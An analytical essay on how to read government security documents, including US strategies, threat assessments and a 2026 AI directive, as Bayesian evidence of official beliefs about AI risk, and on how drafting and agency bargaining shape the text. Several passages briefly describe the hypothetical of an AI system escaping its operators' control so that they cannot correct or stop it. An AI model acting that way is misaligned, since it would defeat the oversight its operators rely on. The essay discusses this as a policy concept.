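# Reading public national security documents as evidence of what governments believe about AI risk

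## What the documents are and what a government's belief means

National governments publish many documents about their own security, including statements of aims, descriptions of threats, and orders to officials that they have decided to release. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears regularly in these documents. In March 2026, the American intelligence agencies called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" in their annual threat report. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the agencies treated AI far more prominently than they had in 2024 or 2025.

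Researchers and journalists read public national security documents for evidence of what governments believe about AI risk. To do that well, they need to know who wrote each document, for whom and under what obligation. They also need some idea of what it means for a government, which is made up of many thousands of people, to believe something.

### The documents

A national security strategy is a government's published statement of its security aims, the threats it sees and how it will respond. In the United States, the National Security Council, the president's forum of senior security advisers, typically develops the strategy and the president signs it, according to the National War College's *A National Security Strategy Primer*. Section 603 of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the Defense Department, requires the president to send Congress a strategy every year with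 the budget, and a new president to send one within 150 days of taking office. The section is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

Presidents have not always met these deadlines. In *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, Chin, Skinner and Yoo count seven public strategies from Bill Clinton in eight years but only two from Barack Obama over the same length of time. Donald Trump's 150-day deadline passed in June 2025. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November 2025, and the administration released it on 4 December, the evening before the Atlantic Council published *Experts react* (2025). Since 2019 the law has required only a classified report, to which the president may add an unclassified summary.

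Congress also required the strategy to cover vital interests and goals, foreign commitments and defense capabilities, planned uses of national power, and whether the country's capabilities are adequate to carry it out. It did not ask for a separate account of threats, so a president can comply fully without discussing what might go wrong with AI. The 2025 strategy includes AI among five core foreign policy interests and presents it as a contest to win. The White House wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to "drive the world forward."

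A defense strategy applies the president's aims to the armed forces. The Secretary of Defense issues it, and the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section requires one every four years, with an earlier date for a new president's secretary. The secretary must give it to the military chiefs, the combatant commanders and the defense committees of Congress. Congress also requires the strategy to cover "the most critical and enduring threats" to the country and its allies. The Pentagon released the current one on 23 January 2026, with an opening memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, according to HSToday's *Department of War Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). In a passage that DefenseScoop (2026) quoted, the department lists AI among the advances it will adopt to revive defense production. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from a Washington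 research institute, calls the strategy "in effect, a second policy document" and counts 47 references to the president.

An intelligence threat assessment is supposed to describe the world and leave policy to others. The American one is the Annual Threat Assessment, in which the intelligence agencies describe threats to the country for Congress. Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, to submit it to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February. The report must be unclassified, but the director may attach a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The latest edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) used information up to 14 March, so it too was late.

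Presidential directives are orders. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. No statute required it. He cited his authority under the Constitution and the laws, and addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the secretaries of state, war and energy and the directors of national intelligence and the FBI, but not to Congress. The orders have deadlines. The Secretary of War, for instance, had 90 days to update the department's rules on autonomy in weapons. A reader can therefore learn from a directive what officials must do next, which a strategy often leaves open. The White House also presented the memorandum to the public, in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that calls it a "historic directive."

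A national risk register lists the emergencies a country might face, usually with an estimate of how likely and how damaging each one is. The August 2023 edition of Britain's register came from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, with a foreword by Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister. British law requires local emergency services to assess the risks in their areas, but no statute requires ministers to publish the national register. It has no formal recipient, and ministers offer it to emergency planners, businesses and the public. The 2023 edition lists AI among the "chronic" risks, long-running problems that are left off the chart of scored emergencies, and gives no probability for it.

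These documents are less independent of one another than their separate titles suggest. By law, the defense strategy must support the president's strategy. Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, told the House intelligence committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that the threat assessment followed the priorities in the president's strategy, starting with the homeland. The same ranking in all three documents may therefore reflect one decision, made in the president's strategy and repeated in the other two.

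### What "the government believes" can mean

An official judgment is the position an institution has formally adopted, which its individual members may not share. The clearest example is the threat assessment, which describes itself as the Intelligence Community's "official evaluation." Gabbard made the same distinction when she told the committee that what she was presenting "does not represent my personal views or opinions."

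Official judgments can still be hard to identify. Gabbard introduced many of her claims with "the IC assesses" (IC stands for Intelligence Community), but she used the phrase too inconsistently for it to be strong evidence of which claims are formal findings. In the House, she used it for the claim that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not for her warning that humans must stay in control of machines. In her prepared text for the Senate a day earlier, which her office, ODNI, published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the sentence on China also lacks the phrase.

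The substance can change too. According to the Senate text, Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment capacity after the American strikes of June 2025. In the House, Gabbard said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and still intended to rebuild enrichment. The two statements may be compatible, since a government can intend to do something it has not begun, but they leave quite different impressions. Both were presented to Congress within two days as the view of the same agencies.

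Analysts, generals and ministers also hold private views, which vary from office to office. No single official's view is the government's. The public learns of these views through memoirs, leaks and unguarded interviews, if at all.

A working belief is an assumption that a government's decisions depend on, whatever appears in its documents. It need not be anyone's conscious opinion. If an army buys no winter coats, its plans depend on fighting in warm weather, even if every officer would deny assuming this.

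The 2026 defense strategy shows that a government's official judgment, its officials' private views and its actions can differ. The official judgment is that defending the homeland is the military's "foremost priority." Private views were apparently less united, as CSIS mentions reports that military leaders objected to the strategy's changes while it was in draft. CSIS analysts also found that less than 1 percent of a force of roughly two million, counting reserves and the National Guard, was on homeland security missions. They concluded that homeland security did not seem to be driving the size or deployment of the force, despite the strategy's emphasis on it.

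The troop count shows only part of the working belief, though. Missile defense is also part of defending the homeland, and it depends more on money and engineers than on soldiers. The administration had also moved some 11,000 troops to the Caribbean, a deployment it regards as part of the same effort. The department seems to have believed in the priority to some degree and in some forms, but the words alone would have been a poor guide to which forms. For AI, the comparable evidence would be decisions such as how long a military tests a model before giving it to its forces.

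### What "AI risk" can mean

The phrase "AI risk" covers at least four different claims, and American officials made statements relevant to all of them between March and June 2026.

One danger is that a rival will gain the lead with AI that works well. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" and that other powers' progress was already challenging American economic and military advantages.

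Another is misuse by criminals or terrorists. Gabbard gave the example of an August 2025 operation in which unnamed "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort data from governments, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions.

A government may also fear that its own military systems will fail. The agencies observed that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts and wanted "careful human engineering" to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before wide deployment. In his June memorandum, Trump required that the systems his agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The White House defined each term; reliability, for example, is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.

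Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Gabbard came closest to describing this when she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people."

Evidence that a government believes one of these claims is not evidence that it believes another, because the claims concern different causes. In the extortion case, by Gabbard's account, the tool served the people using it, and the harm came from what they wanted. A system that has escaped control does harm because it no longer does what its operators want. An official could be certain that criminals will abuse AI and think the idea of AI escaping control absurd, or the reverse.

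Fear of a rival is an even worse guide, since it often pushes policy the other way. A government that thinks it may lose the lead has a reason to build and deploy faster, and in NSPM-11 the president ordered the most advanced models made broadly available to national security staff "without delay." Fear of losing control is a reason to test for longer first. Officials might hold both beliefs and decide that the safest course is to get there first and be careful on the way. But even many statements about China don't show whether a government fears loss of control.

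The failure of military systems and loss of control are the hardest pair to separate, because officials describe both in the same vocabulary. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed," which operators would lack if they had lost control. An official worried only about faulty target recognition would want that ability too. In the paragraph that requires AI systems to be controllable, the president also demands contract terms or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The fear there is that a supplier could shut the system off. A requirement for "controllable" AI therefore fits several beliefs, and it cannot show by itself which of them the officials who wrote it held.

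The threat assessment has a similar line: "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines." The sentence continues "and how AI is used," which also covers human misuse. It is also a recommendation, and doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control, when that might happen, or which systems would be involved.

### From belief to published text

Even when officials hold a belief firmly and state it precisely among themselves, the statement goes through several stages of revision before the public reads it. Specialized strategies often begin with one strategist or a small team inside a department, according to the National War College, and then go to other agencies for review, where officials bargain over the text and reuse old wording. Material that must stay secret is left out or put in a classified annex, like the one Trump's memorandum promised within 90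 days. Drafters also know that foreigners will read the public text. CSIS notes reports that internal debates about China, during trade talks with Beijing, delayed both the security and the defense strategies in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Strategy* describes such documents as a way to convey intent to audiences inside and outside government. Chin and colleagues write that a president uses the strategy to sell his objectives to Congress and the public and to cajole a bureaucracy that sometimes resists them. Topics can also disappear from public documents. AI-generated disinformation drew much comment at the 2024 threat hearing, Defense One reported, but by 2026 it was almost absent from both the hearing and the assessment, after the administration and its party had dismantled much of the work against it. The agencies may have come to think the danger was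 smaller, or they may have learned that their readers no longer wanted to hear about it.

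## How much a published sentence should change a reader's estimate

A reader of a government warning about AI already has some estimate of how seriously officials take the danger. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely officials were to publish it if they took the danger seriously than if they didn't. If they would have published the same words either way, the reader has learned nothing about what they believe, however grave the words are.

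Analysts have worked on this problem for decades. During the Second World War, staff at the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, studied an opponent's propaganda for signs of what he would do next, and George (1955), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, went back over their methods. The CIA later experimented with Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account by an analyst who took part, writes the rule as one multiplication:

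R = P × L

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterward. Suppose foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. Then the ratio is 2, and the analyst's odds on war double. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

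To find L, the analyst asks how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis in turn were true. A reader can easily stop after seeing that a warning about AI fits a government that fears AI, without asking how well it fits a government that doesn't.

### A worked example

The government and probabilities in this example are invented. The hypothesis is that the government takes some AI risk seriously enough for the risk to affect its decisions. A reader initially gives this a 30 percent probability, or odds of 3 to 7.

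| What the reader observes | Probability if the government takes the risk seriously | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printed warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 36% |
| No warning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| A costly act | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 81% |
| No costly act | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 24% |

For the warning, the reader multiplies 3/7 by 4/3 and gets odds of 4 to 7, or 4 chances in 11, which raises the estimate by about six points. The warning was very likely if the government was worried, but it was also fairly likely if it wasn't, since officials have other reasons to print warnings.

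A government might hold back a weapon that its generals want until engineers have tested it for another year. A worried government does this only three times in ten, much less often than it issues a warning, but a government that isn't worried almost never does it, perhaps three times in a hundred. Seeing a government do this therefore raises the odds that it is worried from 3:7 to 30:7, or from 30 percent to 81 percent.

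That large jump depends heavily on the smallest number in the table. If an unworried government would take the step 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the weapon was late anyway, the ratio falls from 10 to 3 and the estimate reaches only 56 percent. A reader who can't say whether the right figure is 3 percent or 10 percent shouldn't be confident in the 81 percent estimate.

In the CIA's own example, a public statement changes the estimate just as little. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a group of analysts used Bayes' theorem in the mid-1970s to track the risk of war in the Middle East. In his sample calculation, an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. The Israeli finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the chance of such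 a remark at 99 percent if an attack is coming and 80 percent if it isn't, which raises the estimate from 10 percent to 12. The increase is small because finance ministers have reason to talk about scarcity in most years, whether or not an attack is coming.

Schweitzer also described an easier task, identifying the type of military unit at a site from photographs. A group of ten tanks might appear in 90 percent of motorized rifle battalions and 10 percent of infantry units, a ratio of 9. Analysts could check these estimates against known units. Nobody had a similar record for ministers' remarks, so the numbers in the political studies were educated guesses. Schweitzer warned against treating them as more precise than they were.

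Critics at the CIA objected to putting numbers on evidence because analysts would never agree on the figures. The same caution applies to putting numbers on a sentence about AI. According to Zlotnick, defenders of the method replied that analysts disagreed just as much without figures, only less visibly. That reply seems right, though limited. If two readers put numbers on a warning, they can at least find out whether they disagree about how likely a worried government is to publish it or how likely an unworried one is.

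### Repeated and aging statements

Suppose three documents from the invented government contain the same warning. If each one multiplied the odds by 4/3, the estimate would rise from 30 percent to about 50 percent. That calculation is correct only if each document's drafters decided for themselves whether to include the warning. American drafters often don't, since the defense strategy and the threat assessment both follow the president's strategy. If the second and third teams would have copied the warning whatever they thought of it, their copies multiply the odds by 1, and the estimate stays at the 36 percent it reached after the first document.

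Zlotnick found the same problem in the study of crises. A large country threatens a small neighbor for weeks, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. By then the analyst has already concluded that the country is either about to invade or bluffing hard, and it would move troops in both cases. The troop movement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 when it happens, even though it looks decisive in hindsight.

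Defense One's *Men lie, strategies lie—numbers don't* (2026) argues that the frequency of words in the 2026 defense strategy can reveal what was on its writers' minds, and gives the example of a company whose strategy mentions customers five times and shareholders 50 times. That contrast would be worth noticing, but the 50 mentions come from one set of authors in one text, so a reader who treated each as a fresh piece of evidence would become far too confident.

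A statement also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick pointed out that even an analyst who trusted these assurances would not have taken them as a permanent promise, because governments reconsider. Britain's August 2023 risk register is better evidence of what ministers thought about AI that month than of what ministers think now, especially since voters replaced that government in 2024.

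### Silence

In the invented example, a reader who finds no warning should lower the estimate from 30 percent to 18. That is a bigger move than finding a warning produced, because with these figures a reader would expect to find one about two times in three, so its absence is more surprising. The two possible moves balance once each is weighted by how often it happens, so a reader who counts a warning as evidence of concern has to lower the estimate when there is none.

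A document's silence about AI risk is stronger evidence that a government is unworried when a worried government would probably have mentioned the risk there. Suppose officials must list every serious national danger in a register. A worried government would include AI risk 95 percent of the time and an unworried one perhaps 50 percent, so a worried government is one-tenth as likely to leave it out (5 percent against 50). If the register omits AI risk, a reader who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the government was worried should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. For a shipbuilding plan, the chances of a mention might be 5 percent and 4 percent, so silence would leave the estimate at about 30 percent.

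How much an omission should change a reader's estimate depends on the document. If the Annual Threat Assessment leaves out a risk from AI, that is some evidence of what the government believes, because the assessment's purpose is to describe dangers. The same omission from a president's national security strategy is little evidence of what the president believes.

Secrecy can make a published warning evidence that a government is less worried. Officials who are worried may classify what they know, while officials with only a general interest in the subject publish freely. If a worried government would publish the warning 40 percent of the time and an unworried one 50 percent, the absence of a warning should raise a reader's estimate that the government is worried from 30 percent to 34 percent. Few outside readers know enough about a government's publishing habits to rule this out.

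When a topic disappears after several years in print, someone probably decided to remove it, but not necessarily because they had changed their mind about the danger. When AI-generated disinformation all but vanished from the American threat assessment, agencies had a political reason to leave it out even if they still feared it, and no reason to keep it in if they had stopped worrying. The omission was therefore probably about as likely in either case, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

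### The case for reading budgets instead

Some critics think strategy documents deserve very little weight. In a 2022 essay carried by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, the defense analysts Logan and Friedman called the Biden administration's new national security strategy a "predictable sham." They wanted Congress to stop requiring such documents, or the White House to stop complying and see whether anyone objected. Friedman made the case again in CSIS's *Bad Idea* in 2023.

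They define strategy as choosing among good things when there isn't enough money for all of them, and they say the administration made almost no such choices in the 2022 document. It promised to improve democracy at home, confront Russia, contain China, win over the Global South, stop pandemics and suppress corruption, among other aims. Only the passage on the Middle East seemed to show restraint, and there officials renounced "grand designs" without mentioning any change to the forces stationed in the region.

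Logan and Friedman argue that an administration that publicly ranks one program below another makes enemies of everyone attached to the lower-ranked program and gains little in return. So its officials mention nearly everything, and agencies add their own concerns to the text. On this account, a topic's presence in a strategy mostly means that somebody in the government cares about it, which is very weak evidence of what the government as a whole would give up for it.

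Friedman also complains that officials inflate threats to justify the missions they want. His leading example is NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper behind a large expansion of American commitments in the Cold War. NSC-68 overstated how united the Communist world was in an effort to be, as Secretary of State Dean Acheson put it, "clearer than truth." Friedman adds that officials argue in virtually every strategy document that new technologies are making the world more complex and more dangerous.

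For a reader interested in AI, this last observation weakens the evidence most. If officials say something every time, they would say it whether or not they had thought about AI, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the statement should barely change the reader's estimate. This applies to a general remark that AI is transforming security. A sentence that names a particular failure and what would cause it may be stronger evidence, since officials don't write that every time.

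Logan and Friedman recommend looking at the budget, where limited money forces choices between priorities. They wrote that budgets "can tell you far more than any National Security Strategy." In 2022, by their reading, military spending still went mostly to preparing for conventional war in Europe and Asia, and the announced shift away from the Middle East was only talk so far. They acknowledge that contractors, agencies and congressional districts also influence the budget. Congress may fund a program to keep a factory open, so spending needs a likelihood ratio like any other evidence.

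Their argument is strong as a criticism of planning but weaker when applied to belief. A document that is useless as a guide to policy can still be good evidence of what its authors think, just as symptoms are evidence of a disease they did not cause.

Logan and Friedman accept one exception as real strategy. In 2012, under new legal caps on spending, the Obama administration issued a defense strategy outside the normal schedule. It announced that the United States would no longer size its ground forces for counterinsurgency and would reduce its forces in Europe. Logan and Friedman explain that the administration had already made the choice and wanted to justify it. The document therefore can't have guided the decision, but it was excellent evidence of what the administration believed, because officials named what they would cut and no schedule obliged them to publish.

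### What tone toward other countries predicted

Logan and Friedman argued mainly from their reading of American documents, especially the one they were discussing. In a working paper, *Fighting Words*, Gannon (2025) tested whether a much larger collection had any connection with later events, using 449 English-language security documents that 92 countries published between 1962 and 2024. Gannon measured how prominently each government featured every other country, and how warmly or coldly it wrote about that country.

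Prominence is the average of two scores. Gannon's software divided each document into passages and kept the N passages that named at least one country. The first score measures how early a country appears. If its first mention is in the mth of these passages, it scores (N − m + 1)/N, which is 1 for a country named at the start and close to 0 for one named only at the end. The second score is the number of passages that name the country, divided by the number that name the most frequently mentioned country. In Ukraine's 2017 document, the United States scored 0.88 for early mention and 0.56 for frequency, which gave it a prominence of 0.72, compared with 1.00 for Russia.

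Tone is harder to measure, because a writer can use gloomy words about a country while supporting it, for example when mourning the deaths of Ukrainian civilians. So Gannon combined a program that rates vocabulary with a language model that judges whether the writer treats the country as a threat, as a partner or neutrally. He calibrated the results using four people's rankings of sample passages. The final tone score runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying it by prominence gives a single figure for each government's attitude to each country. In 2017, Ukraine's figure was −0.77 toward Russia and 0.43 toward the United States.

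Gannon then recorded whether the two countries were on opposite sides of a new international crisis the following year, and how many official visits one country's leaders made to the other that year. The figures below show the change associated with a one-point rise in the combined score.

| What Gannon allowed for | Odds of a crisis | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | multiplied by 0.005 | multiplied by 15 |
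| Power, distance and type of government | multiplied by 0.004 | multiplied by 4 |
| Lasting differences between pairs of countries | multiplied by 0.35 | multiplied by 2.1 |

(Gannon labels his crisis figures as log odds. Read that way, they would mean that warmer words went with slightly more crises, the opposite of his conclusion, so they must be odds ratios.)

A full point is the distance from indifference to the greatest possible warmth, and most governments move much less than that between editions. A rise of 0.1 is more realistic. After controlling for lasting differences between pairs, a rise of that size is associated with about 10 percent lower odds of a crisis and 8 percent more visits.

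The bottom row matters most here because it removes lasting differences between pairs of countries. Old enemies write harshly about each other and clash often, but readers can learn that without strategy documents. With those differences removed, the row shows whether a government that changes its tone toward one country later behaves differently toward it. Changes in tone do seem to predict visits, based on nearly 6,000 observations. The evidence for crises is weak. The comparison excludes pairs that never had a crisis, which leaves 212 observations, and the result misses the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance. Gannon also did not control for earlier crises or visits, so a quarrel already under way might account for both the harsh words and what followed.

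Some changes of tone only reflect recent events. Ukraine's prominence in the American strategy rose from 0.21 in 2017 to 0.77 in 2022, but the Biden administration published the 2022 strategy after Russia had invaded. The documents can also fail to foreshadow later events. In 2013, a year before Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine's defense ministry was still praising the development of a strategic partnership with Moscow.

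An August 2026 conference abstract, *A Text-as-Data Approach to the Strategic Performance of Interstate Relations*, appears to describe a later version of the study. It reports that the score predicts crises and visits better than similarity in countries' alliances or United Nations votes does. It also reverses a finding from the 2025 version, in which the best predictor of a country's prominence was how much the author's country exported to it. The 2026 abstract gives distance and material power as the main factors. The claim about prediction appears in both versions, but the explanation of prominence is probably not yet settled.

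Gannon's results count against the critics' most extreme claim, that the texts contain no information, but the amount of information is small. In the comparison that removes lasting differences, a fall of 0.3 in the score multiplies the odds of a crisis by about 1.4, close to the ratio for the printed warning in the invented example.

It is also uncertain how much of this information concerns belief. Gannon argues that governments use these documents to change relations as well as describe them, so a hostile passage may help cause the crisis it predicts. Zlotnick saw the same complication in President Kennedy's public warnings to Moscow in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped his warnings would make the missiles less likely, but an analyst applying Bayes' theorem mechanically would have raised the odds that missiles were on the way, because an American president was more likely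 to give such warnings if they were.

### From countries to a technology

Gannon's method would not transfer easily to AI. Most governments regard another country, on balance, as a friend or a rival, but they usually see AI as both a danger and an opportunity. If drafters mentioned AI on every page but divided their sentences about it evenly between hope and alarm, the tone would average out to zero, and so would the combined score. A document that never mentioned AI would get the same score.

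Gannon gives an unmentioned country a prominence of zero, which treats omission as indifference. This is risky even when the subject is a country. By his own account, Taiwan did not appear in an American national security strategy until 1991, although it had mattered to Washington long before.

A larger obstacle is that a reader who estimates a ratio for a sentence about AI can't yet test it the way Gannon tested his scores. Historians have lists of crises and state visits that cover many countries over many years. Nobody has a comparable list of occasions when a government acted, or failed to act, on a belief about AI, and governments have been writing about the subject at length for only a few years.

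Officials also have different incentives when they write about AI than when they write about other countries. When Biden's 2022 strategy promised support for Taiwan's self-defense, officials in several capitals debated the phrase, and its drafters must have expected them to. A careless sentence about AI offends no foreign ministry, so its authors risk less by writing it, which is a reason to give it less weight. On the other hand, diplomats are polite about other countries, and Gannon found that the typical tone was positive except between rivals. Officials have no need to flatter a technology, though they may still be careful about what they say of the companies that build it.

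Climate change is a closer parallel, because it too is a danger without a government behind it. Vogler (2023), in *Barking up the Tree Wrongly?*, studied how defense ministries and other security bodies in 93 countries wrote about climate change between 2000 and 2020, and found three shortcomings in how they presented it. His collection contained 310 documents, according to *National Security Strategies and Climate Change*, a notice from his research institute, IFSH. Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026) compares strategies and risk assessments from six countries, including Germany, Kenya and Vanuatu. Germanwatch found that climate change is now firmly established in these documents but is still discussed mainly in terms of states and stability.

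Security officials are used to writing about states, and they seem to write about new subjects in terms of states too, perhaps including AI. A warning about China's ambitions in AI counts as a reference to AI, so a rise in such references could come entirely from worry about a rival.

Gannon's method of comparing a government with its own earlier statements carries over best. It removes some of the effect of drafters' fixed habits, such as a taste for alarming language, which make comparisons between countries unreliable. For AI, this means looking for sentences that changed between successive editions of the same document, such as the American threat assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Even these editions differ in an important way, because the agencies were writing for a different White House after the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

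## How agencies bargain over the text and reuse old wording

When a sentence about AI changes between two editions of a government document, somebody proposed the new wording and somebody else allowed it. If the sentence stays the same, several officials may have reread it and agreed with it, or nobody may have looked at it. The document rarely shows which of these happened, so it is hard to tell from the text alone what the government believes. But people who wrote such documents have described how they did it, and their accounts give a fair idea of whose beliefs get into the text and whose are left out.

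### From first draft to signature

*How Nation-States Craft National Security Strategy Documents* (Stolberg, 2012) gives the fullest account. Stolberg, a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, interviewed people who had worked on strategies in five countries, including the US strategies of 2002, 2006 and 2010.

Work on the 2002 strategy began in the summer of 2001, when the State Department's planning office wrote a global strategy on its own initiative. Some readers thought it read like a report card. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, then asked Philip Zelikow, an academic at the University of Virginia, for a new draft, which he based partly on George W. Bush's speeches. Bush read the result over a weekend at Camp David and told Rice, "It doesn't sound like me." She spent July to September rewriting it herself. The departments got the text for comment only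 after Bush had approved it, and nobody told them about the approval, so that they would feel free to object. The State Department got some of the changes it wanted, while the Pentagon mostly objected to having a strategy at all.

In 2006 the White House restricted access to the text even more. Two academics on the National Security Council staff, Peter Feaver and William Inboden, divided the chapters between them and went through about 65 drafts. Cabinet members received a paper copy two or three weeks before publication and had 72 hours to answer, also on paper. The departments as a whole first saw the draft five or six days before its release. Even that late, the State Department asked for a change on China and tougher language on Iran.

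Barack Obama's staff consulted more widely in 2010. They sent the draft to the departments before a meeting of deputies and again before a meeting of cabinet members, and used roughly 70 percent of the comments they got back.

A sentence in the 2002 strategy is decent evidence of what Bush and Rice thought, but weak evidence of what the departments thought, because they saw the finished text only briefly. Many more people had to approve a sentence in the 2010 strategy, so it is better evidence of what the departments would accept, though worse evidence of what any one official thought.

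In the Statecraft interview *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, Nadia Schadlow, the 2017 strategy's main author, described a process somewhere between these. She held about a dozen significant meetings with middle-ranking officials from State, Defense, Treasury and Commerce, and asked them to bring two or three pages setting out their views. Treasury was less hawkish on China than the others because it tends to represent investors who want to stay free to invest there. Officials at Defense and on the National Security Council worried that American money was reaching firms that helped the Chinese military. Schadlow listened to everyone and then decided, and not everyone liked the outcome.

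She had learned years earlier, at the Pentagon, that whoever presents the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to respond to it. She also circulated some drafts as PDFs, so colleagues could still point out errors but couldn't easily add words like "robust" and "leverage."

Dean Ball had the equivalent job for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 program for federal AI policy. He worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small White House office that controls no budget. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said his influence came from "holding the pen." Agencies sent in comments, some plainly useful and some in conflict with what another agency wanted, and the person with the pen chose between the conflicting ones. When the plan was released, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that the agencies' comments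 "consistently sharpened, refined, and strengthened" it. An official thanking his colleagues on publication day would probably write that in any case, but it fits what he said in the Statecraft interview after leaving the government.

Who writes the draft probably matters more for AI than for an older subject. Treasury officials know what they think about investment in China, and they notice when a draft contradicts it. Ball found that many people in government had no settled way of thinking about AI, so a drafter with a definite view would have met less resistance. He also described memos that reached him with a policy recommendation, no background and two hours to clear them. If an official clears a paragraph about AI under those conditions, the clearance shows that nothing in it alarmed him at a glance, but it is poor evidence that he agrees with it.

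### Why agencies defend their sentences

Much of the bargaining is over money and authority. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Waiting for the Documents*, agencies fight to add and keep language that supports their existing programs. They fear that an issue or region missing from the strategy will be easier to cut from the budget.

The fear seems reasonable, because the White House expects departments to use the text this way. Bush's drafters never brought the budget office into their work on the 2002 strategy. Stolberg reports that they assumed departments would use the finished document to justify their budget requests. Schadlow gave an example from the 2017 strategy, which called for a border wall. In an argument with other departments or with Congress, the secretary of homeland security could point out that the president had asked for a wall in writing. The wording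 gave the secretary political backing, though it didn't settle the argument.

An agency gains even more when the text mentions it by name. Many recommendations in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begin with the office that is to lead the work, such as the Office of Management and Budget. An official whose office leads a task can ask for staff to do it and object when another office starts doing the same thing. Agencies are given tasks by name even in documents on small subjects. The Obama White House's 2015 national strategy for the health of honey bees included tasks for the departments of Defense and State.

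A paragraph on AI may be in a strategy because some office has an AI program and wants to keep it. Suppose a government's strategy includes a sentence on the need to test advanced models for dangerous behavior, written by the institute that does the testing. The institute's staff probably believe it, since people who think a danger is real are more likely to work on it, and the work may convince them further. But they would also defend the sentence if they had come to doubt it, because their jobs depend on the testing. The officials who approved the sentence may have thought only that it did no harm.

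The same sentence would be much better evidence if it had come from an agency that stood to lose by it, which would make it a statement against interest. A warning about American investment in Chinese firms, for example, would be better evidence if the Treasury had demanded it than if the Pentagon had. But the published text carries the president's signature and doesn't record who asked for what, so an outside reader usually can't tell the two cases apart.

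When agencies can't agree, the drafters often make the wording vaguer until nobody objects to it. The institute gives "strategic partnership" as an example, a phrase that lets a government sound close to a country without promising to defend it. Or the drafters keep both views in different sections, so a country may be a partner in one and a competitor or a threat in another.

### Two voices in one defense strategy

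Readers can sometimes tell that different people wrote parts of a document. Defense One found two editorial voices in the 2026 National Defense Strategy and attributed them to different writers and editors.

One voice is political, with praise for the president, promises to put America first, and phrases like "rudderless war" that dismiss earlier policies. The other sounds like career staff. It uses military planning terms such as "line of effort" and "denial defense," and supports its points with figures on the size of economies. The political voice dominates overall and is strongest in the introduction and conclusion, the parts busy people read.

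Style is uncertain evidence of authorship, because one person can write in both registers and a speechwriter may have completely rewritten a colonel's paragraph. Still, the finding fits the reports that military leaders had objected to parts of the draft. The distinction between the two registers can also help in reading passages about AI in such documents. A promise of American dominance in the political voice is evidence of how the president's staff want to present the subject, while a dry sentence about testing, in planners' language, more likely came from people who will have to run the tests. Although both sentences appear under the same department's name, neither shows what the other group believes.

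### How a committee can adopt views that nobody could hold

Readers can at least see when a document has two voices. A committee can also produce a contradiction even when each member is consistent and each question is settled fairly.

Imagine three agencies that have to agree on a paragraph about a new AI model for the armed forces. The chair asks them three yes-or-no questions and writes down the majority's answer to each.

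| | Could this model escape its operators' control? | Should the armed forces hold back any model that could? | Should they hold back this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Army | Yes | No | No |
| Intelligence service | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency's position is consistent. The science office thinks the model is dangerous and wants to wait. The army agrees that it is dangerous but thinks that arriving late would be worse. The intelligence service would hold back a dangerous model but doesn't believe this is one. According to the paragraph, the majority holds that the model could escape control, that the armed forces should hold back any model that could, and that they should go ahead with this one. That position is inconsistent, because anyone who believed the first two statements would have to reject the third.

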